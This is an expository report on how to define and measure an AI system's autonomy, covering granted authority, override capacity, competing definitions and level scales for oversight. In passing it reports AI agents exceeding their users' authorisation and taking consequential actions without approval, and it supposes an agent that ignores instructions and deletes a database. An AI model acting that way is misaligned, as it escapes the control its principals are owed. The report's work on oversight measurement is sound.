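# Defining and measuring the autonomy of a single AI system

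## Automation, autonomy and delegated authority: the basic terms

The autonomy of an AI system is the degree to which, once in use, it decides and acts without a person directing or approving what it does. For example, a retailer might have a program that reads customers' complaints, looks up their orders and works out what the shop owes them. The retailer can have the program draft each refund for a clerk to approve, or let it send the money itself. Both arrangements are *automation*, meaning that a machine carries out steps that a person would otherwise carry out. The program has more autonomy in the second arrangement because it decides on refunds without a clerk's approval, even though the model is the same and the refunds would usually be the same too.

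Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells call-centre software called Connect, in which AI can either assist a human representative or act without one. AWS's *Amazon Connect enhances its agent assistance capabilities* (2025) describes an AI that pulls up the order history, calculates the refund and guides a representative through the return. In AWS's *Amazon Connect launches Model Context Protocol (MCP) support* (2025), posted the same day, the AI processes the refund during a self-service conversation without an employee. AWS announced a version between these two a year later. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Amazon Connect Customer aims to fix complex problems now* that the AI checks the order and issues the refund itself, calling in a person only if the sum exceeds a limit the company approved in advance or the case needs human judgment.

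From here on, *AI agent* means an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, sending messages or moving money. Lassiter and Bent (2026) point out in *Defining AI Agents* that the term has no standard definition. They contrast OpenAI's definition, which stresses that agents accomplish tasks independently, with Anthropic's, which stresses that the model directs its own process and tool use. Both definitions require some autonomy, but the one used here does not, so an agent can have a great deal of autonomy or practically none.

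The *principal* is the person or organisation that the system acts for and that can give or withdraw its authority. At the refund desk, the principal is the retailer, not the customer who talks to the program. The firm that runs the servers may be a different company. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, separates the principal from the owner, who keeps the agent running and can shut it down. A vendor may own and operate an agent whose authority comes entirely from the vendor's customer.

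*Delegation* is the principal's act of handing over authority. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a transfer of the authority to execute a task. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) also includes the transfer of responsibility and accountability. The narrower definition is safer for measurement. Software can hold authority in the sense that the payments it orders go through. But it has no career or reputation to lose, and agents do not face penalties in the way human decision makers do (Shajari, 2026, *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*), so someone else has to remain accountable.

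Delegation usually comes with terms. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) lists several that a computer can check: a condition (such as only customers in the EU), an expiry date, a cap on how many times one agent may pass the authority to another, or a requirement that several principals sign. In *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), for example, an owner named Alice lets her agent trade up to $50,000 between two set times. The permission lapses automatically after the second time.

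A *decision domain* is a class of decisions with its own stakes, rules and answerable person. Refunds and prescriptions are separate domains because a wrong refund costs a shop some money and a store manager answers for it, while a wrong prescription can injure a patient and a clinician answers for it under quite different rules. Shajari's notation attaches each grant of authority to a particular domain, principal and agent. This is useful because nobody can say whether an agent is authorised until all three are specified.

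An *override* occurs when a person stops, changes or reverses a system's action. The clerk who rejects a draft refund overrides the program, and so does the accountant who recovers the money the next morning.

### Capability and autonomy

*Capability* is what a system can do when allowed to try, and a system that can do a long job alone does not necessarily do so. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat autonomy as a design decision that a developer can make without changing the model, tools or environment. An agent that does very well on benchmarks still has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. In their reverse example, an agent whose only tool is a calculator has high autonomy because it runs in the background all day, processing large volumes of sums without supervision.

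Companies already distinguish between what a system can do and what it may do. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes two systems that ExxonMobil deliberately runs below their technical limit. One finds gaps in the data from drilling sensors, works out the cause and could start the repair on its own. A person still approves the consequential steps, because filling in missing data can corrupt downstream systems if nobody checks it. The other helps engineers work through some 20,000 field reports a year. It could carry out tasks but only gives advice, because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down a well. These are the company's own accounts of its systems, so they illustrate the distinction but do not test it. The paper also notes that the data system could go back to only giving advice without any change in its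 capability rating.

In their framework capability sets a ceiling, and a system should get no more freedom than its skill supports. That is sound advice to a deployer and a poor description of what deployers must do. A shop can hand its refunds to a program that gets a third of them wrong. The program is then incompetent and autonomous at once, and a capability test would pick up only the incompetence. (Whether the clerk keeps her job is a further question again, because AI can replace paid work without holding any authority.)

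### Granted authority, exercised autonomy and technical reach

The word "authority" can refer to what a principal permits a system to do, what the system does, or what it could do. *Granted authority* (G) is the set of decisions and actions that the principal has permitted. *Exercised autonomy* (E) is what the system actually decides and does without a person, whether or not the principal permitted it. *Technical reach* (R) is what the system could do with the access it has. Unlike capability, reach depends on passwords, connections and tools, so a program with limited capability can still have extensive reach if it has the company's bank login.

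E always lies inside R, because a system cannot do what its access does not allow. Nothing else about the three sets is fixed, and at the refund desk they come apart easily:

- An agent may refund up to $200 on its own but forwards every case to the clerk anyway. It has authority that it does not exercise (G without E).
- The limit is $200 and the agent pays out $500. It exercises autonomy that nobody granted (E without G).
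- The instructions set a limit of $200, while the payment account behind the agent would clear $10,000. Its reach exceeds its authority, whether or not it ever uses the difference (R without G).
- The manager lets the agent cancel shipments, but nobody has connected it to the warehouse. It has authority beyond its reach (G without R).

An agent's reach probably exceeds its authority in most cases, and there is a technical reason for this. *Overlaying Governance* notes that limiting everything an agent might do is hard, while limiting the resources it can access is more manageable. A firm can easily decide whether an agent gets into the payment system, but it is much harder to decide in advance which payments the agent will make once inside. One remedy is to reduce the agent's reach until it matches its authority. 최 (2026), in *AWS, 기업 AI 에이전트에 업무 절차 연결 지원*, describes an AWS feature that takes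 this approach. The agent chooses when to start a refund and supplies the order number and the reason, but the eligibility check, the manager's approval and the payout then follow in an order that the company has fixed and the agent cannot change.

Complaints about AI agents exceeding the authority their users gave them are well documented. Mittal and colleagues searched 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents and found 4,367 that described an agent departing from what its user expected. Some of these agents went beyond the scope of the request or took consequential actions without approval. People post about what annoys them, so these counts do not show how often agents fail, and the researchers do not treat them as a failure rate. Overstepping is a different fault from doing the job badly. The researchers cite work by Pochampally and colleagues in which users often regretted delegating when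 an agent overstepped its authorisation, even when they rated the result a success.

G is often vague. Someone who tells an agent to fix a piece of code has not said which files it may touch or whether it may install new software. Even when the limits are clear, a party that needs to know them may not be able to see them. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that a bank may see what a shopping agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised. A complete log of E is therefore not enough to detect an overstep without a record of G.

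G can also change when the system does not. Shajari gives the example of a trading agent that was approved on assumptions about market volatility and liquidity. When a severe disruption breaks those assumptions, the agent's authority may shrink from live trading to smaller positions, to trades that a human must approve, or to recommendations only, even though its model, strategy and credentials stay the same. A measurement of authority therefore needs to include the date it was made.

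### Where the person stands

A person can have one of three roles in a system's action, which engineers often call being in the loop, on the loop and out of the loop. A person in the loop must approve the action before it takes effect. A person on the loop supervises the system and can stop the action, which otherwise goes ahead. A person out of the loop learns of the action afterwards, if at all.

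The human's position depends more on the type of action than on the product. In Amazon's refund service, for example, a human is involved only in refunds above the limit. The position also does not determine how much control the person has. A clerk with four seconds per refund is formally the approver but approves nearly everything. Actual control depends on *override capacity*, the chance that a person who should step in does so in time and with effect. Suppose a supervisor notices 80% of the bad refunds, reacts in time to 70% of those she notices, and has a stop button that works 90% of the time. Her override capacity is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about one half, even though the organisation chart shows a human in charge of every payment.

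Each part can fail separately. Whether a person notices a problem depends on their workload, and Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "span of control" from the study of organisations to ask how many agents one expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors. Whether a late reaction still helps depends on the action, because a person can discard a draft email but cannot take back a sent email, a trade or a database deletion. Withdrawing authority may also come too late. Shajari describes an approved order that is still queued when the agent's trading limit falls; a system that treats the order as already approved will still execute it. Different parties may also hold different powers to intervene. In Ferreira's account, revoking an agent's mandate ends its authority to act for the principal, while shutting it down ends its operation. If the customer holds one power and the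 vendor the other, a customer who wants the agent to stop immediately may have to contact the vendor.

### Authority, override capacity and breadth

A system is autonomous to the extent that it has authority to decide and act, people cannot or do not override it, and both are true across several decision domains. Each component needs its own measurement because any one can be high while the others are low.

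A purchasing agent that can order a million dollars' worth of stock has a lot of authority. But if every order waits two days in a queue that an attentive buyer reads and can cancel, its override capacity is high, and if the agent only orders stock, its breadth is a single domain. Judging the agent only by the size of its orders would then badly overstate its autonomy.

The hurried clerk's refund program is the opposite case. It has no authority to pay anyone, and it works in one domain, but hardly anyone ever corrects it. An inspection of its permissions would find a drafting tool. In practice its drafts are the decisions. (A low rate of rejection is not enough to establish this. The clerk may be approving nearly everything because nearly everything is right, which is why override capacity concerns the cases in which a person *should* step in.)

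A system can also have breadth without authority. An office assistant that drafts customer replies, expense claims, job adverts and supplier contracts works in four domains, but it decides nothing if a competent person reads and signs each draft. If it is given authority in all four, four different people answer for what it does and each sees only a quarter of it, a change that no single-domain test would detect.

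Even authority alone is hard to reduce to a single number, let alone all of these properties together. Shajari shows that two grants of authority can be impossible to rank. If an agent gains the right to issue larger refunds but loses the right to change delivery addresses, its authority becomes wider in one respect and narrower in another. Any single score has to assume how much weight each right deserves, and that weighting needs to be justified.

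### Who needs the measurement

Developers need a definition and measure of autonomy to decide which actions an agent may take on its own and which should wait for a user's approval. Deployers need them to decide how much of its capability to let each new system use. Zheng and colleagues want ratings that different reviewers would agree on, because ratings may inform whether a system goes into service, which controls apply and who is accountable for it.

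Regulators often focus on when a person must be available. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) covers a state rule that takes effect on 1 January. Businesses whose customers are stuck with a chatbot must try to reach a person within 15 minutes or call the customer back. The rule regulates the handoff to a person without limiting the chatbot's capability.

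Fortune (2026) described a proposal from researchers that sorts AI jobs by the money they put at risk. For a slide deck or a report, holding the fee in escrow until someone has verified the work is enough. A currency-trading agent needs access to the user's capital before anyone can check the outcome, so the researchers would let an underwriter charge a premium and promise to reimburse the user if the agent fails. To set that premium, the underwriter would want to know how much money the agent is permitted to move, how much it is able to move, and how likely it is that someone would stop it.

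## Competing definitions of autonomy

Researchers, companies and public bodies define the autonomy of an AI system in at least five ways, and a system that is autonomous under one definition may not be under another. Philosophers have also disagreed about what autonomy means in people. In *Governance of Artificial Agency and AI Value Chains*, Casanovas and Noriega (2026) quote Gerald Dworkin's remark that authors agree on little about autonomy except that persons have it and that it is desirable. Writers on AI cannot assume that machines have autonomy or that it is desirable in them.

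Four systems bring out the differences:

- A thermostat turns on the heating whenever the room falls below the temperature a householder chose.
- A robotaxi drives a passenger to the address she typed in. Nobody sits at the wheel, and she can change the address or end the trip.
- A coding agent edits files and runs commands to complete a developer's request. The developer has switched off the setting that makes it ask before each action, though he can still interrupt it.
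- A trading program buys and sells shares by fixed price rules. The man who wrote the rules and owned the account has died, and nobody has noticed that the program is still running.

### Acting without people

The simplest definition of autonomy, used by Lassiter and Bent, is an agent's ability to operate without human intervention or guidance. They draw on *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (2026), an Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) working paper that compares existing definitions of AI agents.

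This definition is easy to quantify. One metric in Lassiter and Bent's compendium is the human intervention rate, the share of tasks in which a supervisor had to approve, roll back or otherwise correct something. Another divides the number of interventions by the number of steps. The two can differ widely for the same agent. If an agent is given one task that takes 200 steps and a person intervenes once, the rate is 100% per task and 0.5% per step.

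Neither figure reflects what the system was deciding. A thermostat that nobody touches all winter has a perfect record, and so does the dead man's trading program. The figures also do not distinguish a system that needed no correction from one that nobody was watching.

The word "ability" causes a further problem, because the coding agent was just as able to work alone before the developer switched off approvals. Read literally, the definition implies that the switch made no difference to the agent's autonomy. An OECD scale that Lassiter and Bent reproduce avoids this problem by grading the person's role instead. A system has low autonomy with a person in the loop, medium with a person on the loop and high with a person out of the loop. Switching off approvals moves the coding agent from low to medium.

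### Choosing a course of action

The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, set a stricter test in 2016. In a passage that Casanovas and Noriega quote, the board calls a system automated, but not autonomous, if its rules permit no deviation. An autonomous system must be able to put together different courses of action and choose among them, using what it knows about the world, itself and the situation.

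That rules out the thermostat and the trading program, however long they run unattended. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) also excludes algorithmic traders in general. They interact on exchanges in great numbers, but they rigidly carry out strategies that firms wrote for them, so any collective pattern results from the firms' choices. Under the paper's definition, an autonomous agent can take a high-level goal from its user, as long as the agent makes most of the decisions about how to reach it. A robotaxi therefore qualifies even though the passenger chose the address.

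It is hard to say where following rules ends and choosing begins. In *The Start Button Problem*, Calderonio (2025) imagines a car factory that runs by itself once a person presses a button. One day a part is missing, so the robots repurpose other parts and build a car that differs from the blueprint. Although the robots seem to have come up with a new course of action, Calderonio denies that they decided anything, because they were executing a program that provided for adaptation from the start and would have done nothing if nobody had pressed the button.

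If that argument rules out the factory as autonomous, it rules out all software too. The Defense Science Board partly conceded this, writing that no machine or person is autonomous in the strict sense, and it sometimes preferred to speak of autonomous capabilities. Calderonio is mainly concerned with responsibility, and the start button is good evidence that a human began the process. But it is poor evidence of how much that human controls afterwards, since the dead man also pressed a start button.

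A more usable test is whether the designers fixed the system's response to a given situation in advance. Under this test, autonomy is a matter of degree, and an evaluator would need to see the code or try the system on unfamiliar cases. Supervision still doesn't affect the result, so a coding agent that can compose and compare plans passes even if a developer must approve every step.

### Having no principal

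Ferreira defines autonomy by the agent's relationship to other parties. His central term is the *mandate*, a record of what an agent may do on a principal's behalf, which the principal created and can revoke. An agent is delegated at time *t* if it has an operative mandate, J(t), and autonomous if it has none (J(t) = ∅).

He represents this as a *delegation graph*, whose nodes are people, agents, sub-agents and tools. Each arrow is an act of delegation from one node to another, and carries goals, context, authority and accountability. An agent is autonomous if nobody retains authority over it through an incoming arrow.

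The arrows follow two rules. First, authority can shrink along a chain but cannot grow. If D(i, j) is the set of actions that party *i* delegates to agent *j*, and B(j) is the set that *j* has permission to take, then B(j) ⊆ D(i, j). Second, when several parties impose hard limits, the agent may do only what all of them allow, which is the intersection of their permitted sets. The robotaxi has one arrow from the passenger and another from the company that runs it. If the passenger would accept 80 miles an hour but the company's limit is 65, the car may not exceed 65.

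Where the goals came from does not matter. An agent built by another agent is autonomous from its first step if the builder keeps no authority over it. An agent whose owner chose its goals is also autonomous if the owner gave up the authority to change them.

Ferreira applies these labels only to systems that qualify as agents. An agent must have standing intentions, perceive its situation, appraise what matters, choose its behaviour within constraints, and revise what it does in response to feedback. A thermostat is not an agent, but its temperature setting is a minimal mandate because the householder gave it that task and can change it. In Ferreira's terms, it is therefore a "delegated system". The trading program is not an agent either. A dead man cannot revoke its task, so unless an heir or executor has taken over that power, the program has no mandate and is an "unmandated system". Had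 he left behind an agent that could weigh up the market for itself, it would have become an autonomous agent when he died.

### A property of the deployment

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses "autonomy" informally to mean the degree to which an agent operates independently of human direction and oversight, and does not attempt a precise definition. It treats autonomy as a property of a deployment rather than of a model, because the model's behaviour, how the user supervises it and the design of the product all affect how autonomous the agent is.

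Coding agents best fit the view that autonomy depends on the product, the user and the model together. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks the user to approve each action by default. A developer can turn approvals off, and may compensate by watching more closely and interrupting when something looks wrong. The model also affects its own autonomy, since it can stop to ask a question when it could have continued. The same model can therefore be much more autonomous for one developer than for another.

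This definition is more realistic than one that covers only the software, but it is harder to apply because an observer rarely sees the whole deployment. Anthropic warns that an agent that appears in its records to act alone may have a human reviewer at a later step. The definition also gives no rule for combining the three influences, so it is unclear whether autonomy rises or falls when the model asks fewer questions while the user watches more closely.

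In *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026) identify a gap in the literature, which often treats autonomy as something that emerges in use even though developers could account for it while building the system. Feng and colleagues' view of autonomy as a design choice would fit this criticism better. Autonomy can depend on both design and use. For example, a developer can add an approval button, but users may press it without reading what they are approving.

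### Several dimensions instead of one

The last group of definitions breaks autonomy into parts. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) adopts the view that autonomy is continuous and depends on self-directedness, self-sufficiency and the context of deployment. Casanovas and Noriega report a fuller scheme by Sartor and Omicini (2016), who distinguish three aspects:

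- *Independence* covers whether the system can do the task alone and whether an organisation has entrusted it with doing so.
- *Cognitive skill* is how well it can gather and analyse information, make a decision and carry it out.
- *Cognitive architecture* is whether it is directed at a purpose, adapts its internal states to its surroundings, and represents its goals and the means of reaching them.

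A system can have one aspect without the others, and Sartor and Omicini warn that mismatches can cause malfunctions and legal liability. The trading program, for example, has a lot of independence but very little skill, so it will keep applying its price rules even when the market no longer resembles the one its author knew. Averaging the two scores would make the program look moderately autonomous and hide this danger.

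Few official definitions make such distinctions. In *Mind the Gap*, Jego (2026) examined eleven regulatory instruments and industry frameworks, including the EU AI Act, and criticised the legal definitions for treating autonomy as a quantity on a single scale.

A single scale does have its uses. Trumpler and colleagues assess autonomy along three dimensions (user delegation, consultation and collaboration) but combine these into one score so that a company can track it over time. They tested the score in a simulation of the beer distribution game, a standard exercise in which firms along a supply chain order stock from one another. Overall, autonomy was only weakly related to a firm's costs, but firms further up the chain did better with more autonomy, while those nearer the customer did worse. This pattern would have been harder to see in a list of separate ratings. However, people lose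 information when they keep only the combined score and discard the ratings for each dimension.

### The four cases compared

Ferreira himself classifies thermostats, self-driving vehicles and coding agents. The other verdicts in the table come from applying the wording of each definition.

| Definition | Thermostat | Robotaxi | Coding agent, approvals off | Dead man's trading program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
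| Acts without people | Yes | Yes | Mostly; the developer can interrupt | Yes |
| Chooses its course of action | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Has no principal | No; a delegated system | No; delegated | No; a delegated agent | It has no principal, but it is too simple to be an agent |
| Property of the deployment | Low | High for the driving, low for the destination | High, depending on the developer and the model | Unclear; it follows old instructions and nobody oversees it |
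| Several dimensions | Independent, little skill | Independent and skilled, but others set its goal | Skilled and free to choose its methods, but others set its task | Independent, little skill, no supervision |

The first two definitions give different results for a thermostat. It is highly autonomous if autonomy is measured by how rarely people intervene, but not if it is measured by the number of alternatives a system can choose from, because a thermostat has none. Measuring autonomy by intervention rates alone therefore ranks some of the simplest machines in a building among the most autonomous.

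The disagreement over the robotaxi is about whether an autonomous system must choose its ends or only its means. The car meets the Defense Science Board's definition because it chooses its lane, its speed and when to brake. For Ferreira, the passenger has a mandate over the car because she chooses where to go and can change her mind.

A security team would most want to know when a developer turns off the coding agent's approvals, but the definitions disagree on whether this changes the agent's autonomy. The agent's classification stays the same under Ferreira's definition, because the developer remains the principal, and under the Defense Science Board's test, because the agent's capacity to choose has not changed. Turning approvals off does change the human intervention rate, which counts approvals, and it changes the agent's autonomy under Anthropic's definition, the OECD's four-step scale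 and the lists of dimensions that include the context of use.

The trading program's code and behaviour stay the same when its owner dies. Neither its intervention rate that week nor an inspection of the software would show a difference. Ferreira's classification changes, however, because nobody holds authority over the program any longer. Anthropic's would change only if the owner had been monitoring it.

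### Does a robotaxi have to be delegated?

Ferreira's definition is the furthest from ordinary speech, since it excludes the machines that most people call autonomous. He reasonably argues that using one word for both the ability to work without help and the authority to choose the goal would obscure who is in charge. An experienced taxi driver, for example, can find the airport without help, but the passenger decides to go there. Ferreira calls the driver's kind of independence operational self-sufficiency, which any agent can have, whether or not it has a principal.

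Ferreira's definition also determines who is answerable for an agent's behaviour. The principal is answerable while a mandate is in force, and the agent's current owner is answerable otherwise. For example, a company might have 300 agents, one of which still carries out the instructions of a manager who left in March. If nobody has inherited her authority over it, Ferreira's test would single it out, whereas a ranking by intervention rate might place it next to dozens of well-run agents.

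His separation of authority from the power to shut a system down also has some merit. The firm that hosts the dead man's program can shut it down in a minute, but has no authority to tell it to sell the shares gradually or put the money into bonds. Similarly, an electricity company can stop every machine in a factory without having a say in what the factory makes.

Ferreira's definition has serious problems as a basis for measurement. Almost every commercial system has a principal of some kind, so the definition classifies almost all of them as delegated, including the thermostat, the robotaxi and the coding agent. Ferreira grades how fully a system has the elements of agency, but not how freely a delegated agent operates. Trumpler and colleagues leave ownership of the goal with a human at every level of autonomy, so Ferreira would not consider even a system at the top of their scale autonomous.

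Authority can also be purely nominal. Suppose the trading program's owner is alive but forgot about it years ago. He could revoke the program's mandate if he remembered it, so its authority still seems to be delegated. In practice, its situation is the same as that of the dead man's program, with the same money at risk and nobody watching.

The boundary between stopping a program and directing it is less firm than Ferreira needs it to be. A hosting firm that switches the program off every night and on again at ten in the morning has set the program's trading hours. Ferreira accepts that an owner who records goals for an agent and keeps the authority to override them is a principal, but there is no obvious point at which repeated, selective use of an off switch becomes that kind of authority. The OECD's scale instead gives a system a lower rating if a person can stop it. This approach is better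 for questions about control, because a system is less dangerous if somebody can stop it in time.

The oddest result of Ferreira's definition is that an agent becomes autonomous if its principal withdraws its mandate but leaves it running, and nobody else has authority over it. If autonomy were measured by how much authority the agent holds, the same act would reduce it to zero. An agent that ignores its instructions and deletes a database remains delegated rather than autonomous as long as its mandate stands. Ferreira treats the deletion as a violation of authority, which he scores separately.

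Ferreira's definition therefore works better as a question to ask about every system than as a measure of autonomy. An assessor should record whether anyone holds authority over the agent and, separately, who can shut it down and how quickly. Ferreira would probably not object to the second entry, since he wants every agent, autonomous or not, to have an identifiable owner who can stop it in practice.

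### Why authority is not the same as autonomy

Ferreira treats delegation and autonomy as opposites, while others treat delegation as the source of autonomy. The Defense Science Board begins its definition by stating that autonomy "results from delegation of a decision to an authorized entity". In the memorandum explaining its definition of an AI system, the OECD describes autonomy as the degree to which a system can learn or act without human involvement after humans have delegated autonomy to it.

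Trumpler and colleagues, citing Fuchs, Passarella and Conti (2023), argue that delegated authority should not be equated with autonomy. Their "authority" is granted authority, and their "autonomy", which is how independently the agent makes decisions in practice, is close to exercised autonomy. This distinction is compatible with the Defense Science Board's wording, because a grant of authority can allow a system to act alone without determining how often it does.

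*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) makes a related distinction for regulated workplaces, between how much human involvement an agent requires and which data and systems it may access. An agent with access to every patient file in a hospital might need a clinician's approval at each step, while one with access to a single calendar might run all year unattended. Different rules apply to each dimension. For example, privacy law may restrict access to the files, while another rule requires a person to make the diagnosis.

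Measurements that ignore the distinction between what an agent may do alone and what it does alone will contain errors in both directions. Suppose three warehouses use ordering agents, and each agent handles 100 orders in a month. The agents in Leeds and Lyon may each spend up to $50,000 per order, and the one in Lisbon may spend up to $500. The Leeds and Lisbon agents each place 95 orders without consulting anyone. The Lyon agent asks a buyer about 90 of its orders, though it doesn't have to.

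An audit of permissions would rate Leeds and Lyon equally and Lisbon far below them. It would not show that a person sees nine in ten of Lyon's orders but only one in twenty of Leeds's. An audit of activity would rate Leeds and Lisbon equally, even though a single bad order in Leeds could cost a hundred times as much as one in Lisbon. Either audit could be accurate and still mislead the company about where to put its one spare supervisor.

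The gap can also develop over time. If Lyon's buyer starts telling the agent to stop bothering her, it might soon place 95 orders alone as well, without anyone formally approving the change or editing the permissions file.

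## Rating a system from its design: level scales and code inspection

An assessor can rate a system's autonomy without running it. One way is to audit its permissions, as in the audit that rated the Leeds and Lyon warehouses equally. Another is to read the documentation, written requirements or source code and then place the system on a scale. Such a rating is cheap, and a company can have it before the system handles a real order. It mostly captures granted authority and technical reach, because exercised autonomy can be observed only once the system is running.

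### From ten levels to four stages

The best-known scale comes from research on undersea vehicles. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people operate the arms and sensors of remote submersibles, and how this changes as the computer takes over more of a search or recovery task. They described ten levels between full human control and full computer control. Researchers usually cite the levels in roughly this form:

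1. The computer offers no help.
2. It offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if asked.
9. It acts, and its own program determines whether to inform the person.
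10. It decides everything and acts without regard to the person.

A person is in the loop at level 5, on the loop at level 6 and out of the loop from level 7. The refund program that drafts payments for a clerk is at level 5. It would be at level 7 if it paid customers itself and emailed the clerk afterwards. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the person finds out, so the scale measures both who decides and who is told.

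A single level also describes a system poorly if the system does several things. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000), Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens therefore rated four functions separately: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (2020) relates these functions to the stages by which people sense, perceive, decide and respond, each of which depends on the one before. If a program finds the customer's order and calculates the refund, but the clerk decides whether to pay it and makes the payment, the program is highly automated in the first two functions and has little or no automation in the other two.

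Separate ratings help designers because automation may suit one function but not another. *Human-AI communication for human-human communication* (2022) gives the example of a ground proximity warning system, which detects that an aircraft is flying towards the ground and alerts the pilots, who must then respond. Its successor takes control if the pilot does not react, which puts it at level 7. The choice between the two systems depends on how well pilots perform, how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of an error would be.

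Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, called the ten levels "mind-limiting" because they imply that more automation must mean less human control. He proposed separate axes for automation and human control, and wanted designers to aim high on both. Anti-lock brakes, for example, give the driver more control of the car by pulsing the brakes faster than any driver could. His criticism is convincing for whole products, but the trade-off is harder to avoid for a single decision, because the clerk either approves a refund before it goes out or does not.

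### Five roles for the user

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang built a five-level scale around the user, with each level named after the user's role. Because they treat autonomy as a design decision, they kept the model, tools, environment and request the same at every level and varied only how the agent works with its user. In their example, the user asks for research on generative AI in the United States.

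| Level and role | What the agent does | What the user can still do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Suggests searches, summarises reports and completes code when asked | Plans and runs the whole job |
| 2. Collaborator | Drafts a plan and works on its share of the tasks | Edits the plan, does some tasks, takes over the agent's work at any time |
| 3. Consultant | Plans and does the work, asking for advice along the way | Comments, pauses the agent and requests changes, but may be unable to take over |
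| 4. Approver | Works alone until it needs a password or a signature on a consequential action | Chooses in advance what needs approval, then approves or rejects |
| 5. Observer | Does everything, and works around obstacles by itself | Reads the activity log and can press an emergency off-switch |

Levels 3 and 4 are easy to confuse because the user has a veto at both, but at level 4 she no longer shapes the options. For example, a level 3 agent might ask what the user wants from the final report, while a level 4 agent picks a bullet-pointed format and asks for a yes or no.

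These levels describe the ways to intervene that the developer built in, so a system is still at level 4 if its approver clicks "yes" without reading. Feng and colleagues list this rubber-stamping as an open problem.

They also propose *autonomy certificates*, which would state the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. The developer would give an outside body, such as a government institute, a nonprofit or a company, a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", a documented argument that the agent stays at or below a stated level. The outside body would run private tests and either issue the certificate or ask for changes. If the developer later added a tool that could alter a database, the agent would need a new certificate, because the tool creates new situations in which the agent might or might not ask for approval.

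A certificate could direct safety testing to the right component. For a level 5 agent, testers would concentrate on long-term planning, and for a level 3 agent, on the part that determines when to consult the user. A certificate could also correct a weakness in AI companies' safety policies. Some of these policies treat a system as more dangerous if it can earn money unaided, but an agent that needs only one click of approval to earn money poses much the same risk.

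Feng and colleagues suggest verifying an agent's level with a run-time test. An evaluator first gives the agent no help, then adds help until it passes, and the level depends on how much it needed. But an agent that could pass alone would be rated level 5 even if its developer had built it to ask before every step. The test would then measure capability, which Feng and colleagues want to keep separate from autonomy. An issuer who wants to certify a maximum level should instead try to get the agent to act above it.

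### The strongest action without a new decision

Companies that run large online services use AI to detect and repair faults, a field known as AIOps. Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, rank these systems by the strongest thing each one does without a new human decision:

- Level 0 systems score or rank the data that people supply.
- Level 1 systems, or copilots, retrieve information and recommend a diagnosis.
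- Level 2 systems choose their own queries and investigate, but can only read.
- Level 3 systems prepare an action, or execute one that a person has explicitly approved.
- Level 4 systems detect a fault, investigate it and carry out reversible repairs that people approved in advance.

(Level 3 sits awkwardly with the rule, since the approval is itself a new human decision.)

This ranking can differ sharply from a ranking by user role. Suppose an agent investigates an outage all night, runs hundreds of queries of its own choosing and posts a diagnosis in the morning. If nobody could steer it, the user was an observer and the agent belongs at the top of Feng and colleagues' scale. On Zhao and colleagues' scale, it would be at level 2 because it changed nothing, and a much simpler controller with standing permission to restart a frozen server would rank above it.

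Under this rule, harmless activity cannot lower the rating of an agent that has a dangerous power. If an agent makes 999 harmless lookups and deletes one database, the deletion determines its level. But the level does not show whether the agent uses that power daily or once a year.

Zhao and colleagues applied the scale to 22 systems that use language models. Fourteen were copilots, six were read-only investigators, and two could make changes, both within a restricted set of tools or transactions. Researchers had tested one of these two in a user study and the other on interactive testbeds, but neither in a controlled comparison of outcomes in a live service. One copilot study covered more than 40,000 incidents at Microsoft, but the system ranked at level 1 because engineers made the decisions.

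The ratings depend on what each system did in its published evaluation, regardless of what its architecture might permit. This is a sensible defence against marketing claims, but it also means the survey describes the research literature up to August 2026 and may understate what companies run privately.

### Writing authority into the requirements

A customer ordering a system can specify its autonomy before anyone builds it. Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026), in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, complain that development teams bury such decisions in prompts and tool settings. They propose an Agentic Delegation Policy, a document that places each action in one of three tiers. An agent may take autonomous actions without review, may propose advisory actions but needs a person's approval to take them, and may never take prohibited actions, whatever its instructions.

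One example policy covers a system that prepares hospital patients for discharge. The system is allowed to read charts and compare medication lists on its own, and to draft discharge instructions for a clinician to approve. It is not allowed to sign the discharge order, send instructions to the patient or change a standing medication order. The policy also specifies when the system must stop, for instance if data has been missing from the chart for two hours, and when it must refer a conflict to a clinician.

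A second document, the Agency Justification Record, is completed first to determine whether the job needs an agent at all. One of its six criteria is a measurable advantage that the team commits to in advance. The discharge system would have to cut delays and medication errors by at least 20% over 90 patient episodes. On paper, the system meets all six criteria. An agent for reviewing code fails four, mainly because its task is predictable and it only needs to read the proposed changes, so the recommendation is to use a simpler program.

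The tiers show differences between actions that a single number would hide, which is a common objection to level scales. The discharge system has no single level because it is fully autonomous for reading charts but has no authority over prescriptions. The prohibited tier is particularly useful because the other scales cannot mark an action as never allowed. The policy also gives an auditor a written record of the authority granted.

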